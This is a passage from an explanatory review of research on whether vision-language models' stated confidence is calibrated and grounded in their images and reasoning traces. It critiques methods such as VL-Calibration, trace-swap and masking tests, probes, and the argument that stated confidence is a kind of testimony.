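The remaining miscalibration is large. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, accuracy plus ECE falls only from 95.6% to 91.8%. This sum approximates the model's average stated confidence if it was overconfident nearly everywhere. Stating each benchmark's overall accuracy on every question would have given a Brier score of 0.232 or lower, better than 0.300.

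Damaging the images barely lowered the models' accuracy. With ordinary GRPO, Qwen2.5-VL 7B got 63.0% right on clean images and 61.8% on severely damaged ones, so a calibrated model's confidence should have dropped by about one percentage point. The second penalty trained the models to lower their confidence by more than that, and it probably helped because their confidence was too high everywhere.

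The results for the ranking penalty need replication before anyone relies on them. For both Qwen models, adding the penalty alone raised accuracy by exactly 3.0 points on clean, mildly damaged and severely damaged images, and raised both ECE and the Brier score by exactly 0.010 in every case. Separate measurements almost never agree that closely. The paper also doesn't report AUROC, the natural measure of whether right answers now get higher confidence than wrong ones.

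### Tests that are still missing

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* contains the best test of VL-Calibration outside its usual benchmarks. In that test, the trained models gained much less on MM-Vet and GQA than on the mostly mathematical benchmarks. The paper also reports that the trained models' scores barely depend on their reasoning traces. None of the benchmarks in the four image studies is devoted to documents or medical images, though some include them. Two of ranking-aware calibration's three training collections, M3CoT and ScienceQA, are also among its six test benchmarks.

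All the trained models are small or medium-sized. The largest is Qwen3-VL 30B, which reached an average ECE of 0.082 and an AUROC of 0.767 with VL-Calibration. The only comparison at that size is with P(True), which involves no training, so it doesn't show whether VL-Calibration still beats RLCR, as it did on InternVL3.5 4B with an ECE of 0.103 against 0.209. Xiao and colleagues haven't tried models of 70B or more, and they warn that their reweighting might behave differently at that scale.

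Free-text answers are harder to handle because the Brier reward needs software that can mark an answer right or wrong. This is easy for an option letter or a number, but not for a paragraph about a scan, which may be only partly right. The paper on ranking-aware calibration lists open-ended answers as future work, and so do Zhao and colleagues. A model that writes a long description may also need to state its confidence in each claim, and none of these methods trains it to do so.

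None of the four image studies compared training with simple rescaling. Rescaling can lower ECE without training the model, so a low ECE alone doesn't justify hundreds of hours of computing for training. The argument for training is that it can also raise AUROC and accuracy. The fairest test would compare a trained model with an untrained one after rescaling both on the same labelled questions.

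## Does a calibrated score reflect what the model saw and how it reasoned?

A calibrated score doesn't necessarily reflect what the model saw or how it reasoned, because a model can lower its ECE by learning how often it is right on each kind of question, without checking the answer it has just given. In small Qwen models, stated confidence changes little when researchers alter or hide the reasoning trace, and training for calibration hasn't fixed this. The trained models' confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones, so it contains useful information, possibly taken directly from the image and the question.

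### Calibrated without checking the answer

Suppose half the questions on a test ask a model to read a value off a chart, and the other half ask for an angle in a diagram. The model gets 90% of the chart questions and 50% of the angle questions right. If it states 90% confidence on every chart question and 50% on every angle question, its ECE is zero. Its AUROC is 0.74, because a right answer is more likely than a wrong one to be about a chart. The model can get both scores from the question type alone, without examining any of its answers, and its confidence doesn't help identify which 10% of its chart answers are wrong.

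In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues argue that a model's confidence should depend on the particular trace it produced, meaning its description of the image, its reasoning and its final answer. They tested Qwen3-VL and versions of it trained with VL-Calibration, which teaches a model to rate its perception and its reasoning separately.

### Swapping parts of the trace

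Their swap test replaces one part of the trace and keeps the other two:

1. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, writes five alternative descriptions of the image and five alternative lines of reasoning. For the answer, the researchers pair the original trace with other candidate answers.
2. The model under test reads each altered trace, and the researchers record the probability it gives to each confidence from 0 to 10.
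3. They compare these distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. They count a JSD of 0.1 or less as practically no change.

The table shows how often the confidence hardly changed on four math benchmarks.

| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL 4B | After VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | about 40% | 82–90% |
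| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

At the 8B model size, the figure for the description rose from 64–73% to 70–79%. Yang and colleagues conclude that confidence is largely independent of the trace and that calibration training can make this worse.

The first two rows are weak evidence for that. The prompts for the alternative descriptions and reasoning both required keeping the same final answer, and the description prompt also required text consistent with the image. Two good descriptions of one picture should get the same confidence, so a model whose confidence doesn't change after the swap may be behaving correctly.

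The answer row is more worrying, because confidence in an answer should depend on what the answer is. Some of its comparisons should still show no change. If one of five candidates is right, six of the ten possible pairs compare two wrong answers, which should get equally low confidence.

VL-Calibration's figures also aren't directly comparable with the untrained model's, because the trained model states two confidences and the researchers average their JSDs. If a new description changed the visual confidence by a JSD of 0.18 and left the reasoning confidence alone, as it arguably should, the average would be 0.09 and would count as no change.

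JSD also ignores how far the confidence moves. A model that goes from a 100% chance of outputting 9 to a 100% chance of outputting 10 gets the maximum of 1. A model that goes from a 90% chance of outputting 10 and a 10% chance of outputting 0 to a 60–40 split gets only 0.09, although its mean confidence falls by 30 points.

Yang and colleagues repeated the test with five other methods, including RLCR. According to the captions of those charts, calibration training reduces the independence, which contradicts the main text. The increase may be specific to VL-Calibration.

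### Hiding the trace

In their next experiment, the researchers blocked the model's attention to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its own trace while it produced its confidence score. The model couldn't use the blocked words, but they stayed in place, so the positions of later words didn't shift.

Confidence fell modestly as the hidden share of the image grew to 75%, then rose when the whole image was hidden, sometimes above its original level. This rise appeared with every method tested. Confidence varied less with VL-Calibration than with the untrained model.

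Yang and colleagues expected a steady decline, and they take the rise as evidence that the model doesn't meaningfully consult its trace. Another explanation is that the model may treat a garbled trace, with three quarters of its words missing, as a sign that something went wrong. With the whole trace hidden, the model still has the image, the question and the answer, which is an ordinary situation for a confidence question. The experiment shows that a model can state high confidence without its trace, but not that it ignores the trace when it can read it.

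### When the model writes "wait"

Reasoning models often interrupt their reasoning with phrases such as "wait", "let me recheck" or "I made a mistake". Yang and colleagues found at least one such phrase in 22.5% of Qwen3-VL 4B's 4,025 traces and in 57.2% of VL-Calibration 4B's 5,666. They made two versions of each of these traces, one cut just before the phrase and the other at the end of the sentence containing it. They then added the model's original answer to both versions and measured the confidence for each.

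Confidence did not fall systematically after the phrases in either model, as it should have if the phrases expressed doubt and the confidence reflected it. Confidence before and after the phrases was within 2 points in 78.5% of cases for Qwen3-VL and 49.0% for VL-Calibration. In one example, Qwen3-VL expressed hesitation six times, answered incorrectly and still reported a confidence of 9 out of 10.

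A hesitation should not always lower confidence, though. A model that rechecks its arithmetic and gets the same result has reason to be more confident. "Wait" may also be a stylistic habit learned in training. A better test would check whether confidence falls only after rechecks that find a mistake. VL-Calibration's confidence moved by more than 2 points about half the time, which would be a good sign if it moved in the right direction.

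### Two scores for use of the trace

From these experiments, Yang and colleagues derive two Trajectory-Grounding Scores (TGS). TGS-self compares the model's mean confidence with its own trace visible and with the trace completely hidden:

$$\text{TGS-self} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu_{\text{visible}} - \mu_{\text{hidden}}\bigr], \qquad \mu = \sum_{c=0}^{10}\frac{c}{10}\,P(c).$$

Here $P(c)$ is the probability that the model states a confidence of $c$ out of 10, and the average is over all questions. A score of 0.05 means that confidence is on average 5 percentage points higher when the model can read its trace. Yang and colleagues interpret a positive score as use of the trace, zero as no use of it, and a negative score as "anti-grounding".

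TGS-pair tests whether the model gives good traces higher confidence than flawed ones. Given the right answer, Qwen2.5-VL-72B writes a good trace for each question. The researchers then make three flawed copies, each with one error: a false observation about the image, a mistake in the reasoning, or a changed final answer. TGS-pair is the mean confidence in the good traces minus the mean confidence in the flawed ones, averaged over the three kinds of error. It uses 18,295 pairs for each kind of error, drawn from ten benchmarks.

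These are the averages before and after VL-Calibration:

| | Qwen3-VL 4B | Qwen3-VL 8B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.432 → 0.116 | 0.402 → 0.081 |
| AUROC | 0.537 → 0.764 | 0.561 → 0.768 |
| TGS-self | 0.043 → −0.012 | 0.079 → −0.018 |
| TGS-pair | 0.059 → 0.053 | 0.084 → 0.065 |

The negative TGS-self scores are small. The 4B model's 95% interval is −0.037 to 0.013, which includes zero, and the 8B model's is −0.029 to −0.005. The ECE and AUROC rows come from Xiao and colleagues' own evaluation of VL-Calibration, where some ECEs for the untrained models are impossibly high.

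TGS-self has a more basic problem, which is that an ideal model would score zero. Let $a$ be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, $x$ the image, question and answer, and $\tau$ the trace. The ideal confidence is $P(a=1 \mid x, \tau)$ with the trace and $P(a=1 \mid x)$ without it. Averaged over all the questions, both equal the model's accuracy:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[P(a=1 \mid x,\tau)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[P(a=1 \mid x)\bigr] = P(a=1).$$

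The difference is therefore zero, however much the trace helps. Suppose a model gets 5 of 10 answers right. Without the trace, its stated confidence is 50% on all ten. With the trace, its stated confidence is 90% on the five right answers and 10% on the five wrong ones. The trace raises AUROC from 0.5 to 1, but mean confidence is 50% both times, so TGS-self is 0.

The untrained 8B model was overconfident, and reading its own trace raised its confidence by another 7.9 points. Training removed that increase. Yang and colleagues present this change as a loss of grounding, but a calibrated model should score near zero on this measure. Measuring how AUROC changes when the trace is removed would be a much better test of whether the model uses it.

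TGS-pair doesn't have this flaw, since a model that notices an error should lower its confidence. But when the error is in the description or the reasoning, the final answer is still right in both copies, so a model that worked out the answer from the image would be correct to keep its confidence high. This criticism applies less to VL-Calibration, whose separate visual and reasoning confidences are supposed to rate those parts.

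The changed answers are the most convincing part of the test because each one contradicts the reasoning just before it. Yang and colleagues report that the 8B models reacted most to these answers. But the untrained model's three gaps add up to only about 25 points, so unless one of the other gaps was negative, its confidence was at most about 25 points higher in a right answer than in a changed one. A model that read the trace carefully should show a larger difference.

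The errors aren't easy to spot, however. They change a median of 1.6% of the words in a description and 1.3% in the reasoning. When InternVL3.5 8B was shown both copies side by side, it picked out the flawed one about three quarters of the time, compared with half for guessing.

### Where the useful information might come from

The rise in AUROC after VL-Calibration shows that the trained model doesn't just state a suitable constant confidence. The rise could still come from learning which questions are hard, since the model in the chart example gets an AUROC of 0.74 that way. Recognising hard questions is useful to someone deciding which answers to check.

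The results on the two broader benchmarks are more consistent with this worry. On GQA, which asks about ordinary photographs, the 8B model's TGS-pair fell from 0.145 to 0.011, and on MM-Vet it fell from 0.053 to 0.010. AUROC didn't improve on either benchmark. After training mostly on math-like problems, the model hardly distinguished good traces from flawed ones on everyday images.

The trained models' confidence probably depends partly on the image. Hiding the reasoning trace barely changed their average confidence, but the 4B model's average confidence fell steeply when Xiao and colleagues removed the images from a set of math problems. If the model had only learned to judge the difficulty of each type of question from its text, its confidence would have changed much less.

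The model may also assess the question before it starts to write. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, trained small neural networks, or probes, to predict from a VLM's activations whether its answer would be right. They tested five open models on about 30,000 questions from seven sources, including medical images and financial charts. These are averages over the five models:

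| Method | Reads the model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | after the answer | 0.380 | 0.557 |
| Stated confidence | after the answer | 0.275 | 0.656 |
| Probe (SAPLMA) | after the answer | 0.122 | 0.729 |
| Probe (P(I Know)) | before the answer | 0.093 | 0.766 |
| Probe with blank-image training | before the answer | 0.071 | 0.786 |

The probes that read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer, did better than the one that had access to the answer. The models gave short answers, so this may not hold after long reasoning. The AUROCs also pool sources of very different difficulty. Qwen3-VL 8B got 88.7% of the questions right on POPE and 37.2% on the ten-option version of MMMU-Pro, so telling the two benchmarks apart raises a probe's AUROC.

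A score can depend on an early assessment and still not reflect whether the answer is correct. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) tested eight ways of estimating uncertainty in twelve VLMs on medical questions. When the correct option was hidden, accuracy collapsed, but the uncertainty scores barely changed.

The evidence from Yang and colleagues comes mostly from math problems and from 4B and 8B versions of one model family. They also tested InternVL3.5 8B, which had a low TGS-pair too (0.069), but its language model is Qwen3-8B. These results don't establish how confidence works in much larger models.

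### What happens when the image changes or disappears

The last row of the table above uses black images to teach the probe to care about what the model sees. For each question the VLM got right, Khanmohammadi and colleagues extracted its activations with the real image and with a black one. The probe's training then includes the penalty

$$\max\bigl(0,\;\gamma - (\hat p_{\text{real}} - \hat p_{\text{black}})\bigr),$$

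which disappears once the probe's confidence is higher on the real image by a margin $\gamma$. After training, the probe needs only the real image.

The probe's AUROC was two points higher than that of an otherwise identical probe. It is unclear whether the gain comes from teaching the probe about missing images in general. With white images in place of black ones, the probe for Qwen3-VL 8B had an AUROC of 0.678, below the 0.772 it reached without any blank images.

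The same study shows that a model can state high confidence in an answer that doesn't depend on the picture. The researchers replaced each image with a random one and checked whether the first word of the answer stayed the same. The first word was unchanged for 30% of the questions with Gemma 3 27B and 63% with DeepSeek-VL2. The paper mistakenly calls Gemma the least sensitive to the swap and DeepSeek the most. The models' mean stated confidence in the unchanged answers, measured with the real image, was between 87% and 94%.

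An unchanged word doesn't prove that the model ignored the image. Nearly a third of the questions were yes/no, and a model that looks carefully at both pictures will often give the same answer twice. But stated confidence was still between 77% and 92% for the unchanged answers that were wrong and had a first-word probability above 80%.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured stated confidence only with the real image. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports confidence both with and without it. MedGemma, Google's medical VLM, had a confidence of 57 in its chosen answer with the real mammogram and 95 with a blank image or none. InternVL's confidence also rose, from 18.5 to 57.6. Xiao and colleagues found the opposite on math problems, where even the untrained model became less confident without the images. Without an image, a medical model may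 fall back on the most common finding.

*Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) suggests that confidence can depend more on the form of the input than on its content. When detailed captions replaced the images, ECE rose from 0.088 to 0.254 because accuracy fell while confidence stayed high. Generating a new picture from the caption partly restored calibration, even though the picture couldn't add any information about the original image.

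*How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested two 2B models on scenes in fog so dense that visibility was about two meters. On one task their accuracy was 22% and 26%. Qwen3-VL 2B's average stated confidence was 90% with the standard prompt and 96% when the prompt asked for a low number if the image was too unclear.

### Is stated confidence a kind of testimony?

*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 ICML paper, argues that calibration is the wrong standard for stated confidence. On this view, calibration suits signals that resemble measurements, such as token probabilities, but "I'm 95% sure" is a speech act, like a witness's statement. We judge witnesses by the reasons they give and how they respond to counter-evidence, and the paper treats a VLM as a witness to what is in the picture.

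The paper derives three requirements from this:

- Defeater-sensitivity. A defeater, in philosophy, is evidence that undermines a reason for believing something. A witness who learns that the street light was broken should become less sure of the face she saw.
- A link between reasons and confidence, so that weaker reasons come with a lower number.
- Coherence between what the model sees and what it reads or writes.

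To illustrate its argument, the paper tests Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 image-classification questions, adding noise, hiding parts of the image, challenging the model in text, and applying pressure without new evidence. Claude gave specific visual reasons for its answers, but when the image was only mildly degraded, its stated confidence stayed near the maximum even as the evidence it cited weakened.

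Thirty questions can illustrate a failure but are too few to measure it. Near-maximum confidence is also wrong only if the damage made errors more likely. A model that is right 95% of the time has about a 21% chance of answering all 30 questions correctly, so even a perfect score on a test this small wouldn't show that 99% confidence was justified.

The strongest point in the testimony argument is that calibration describes a population of answers, whereas a user has one answer about one picture. A model that has learned average success rates can be calibrated on familiar questions but not on new ones. A model whose confidence depends on the evidence is more likely to detect the difference. Calibration also counts a right answer as correct even if the model misread the image.

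Stated confidence can still be checked for calibration even if it is a speech act. A weather forecaster's "70% chance of rain" is also a speech act, and meteorologists check such forecasts against how often it rains. The Brier score was invented for that purpose. Meteorologists can use the outcomes to tell whether the forecasts were good without judging whether the forecaster's reasons were convincing.

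Someone who has to act on an answer also needs the probability that it is wrong. Suppose a missed error costs a clinic 20 times as much as having a radiologist reread a scan. Rereading is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 5%. The clinic can't determine whether it is above 5% from a well-argued paragraph about the texture of a shadow.

An evaluator can also measure much of what the testimony view requires as calibration, if they don't pool all the answers. Suppose a model states 95% confidence on clean and noisy copies of the same photographs, and is right 95% of the time on the clean copies and 70% on the noisy ones. The pooled ECE is 0.125. The separate ECEs are 0 on the clean copies and 0.25 on the noisy ones, which shows that the model didn't lower its confidence when the images were noisy.

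Judging a model by its reasons is also risky, since the reasons may have little to do with the answer. In the mammography study, which used radiologists' scale for suspicious findings, the written reasoning of Lingshu, a medical VLM, reached the right category in 57.6% of cases, but its final answer was right in only 10.3%. For Qwen2-VL 7B, the reasoning was right in 2.3% of cases and the answer in 15.4%.
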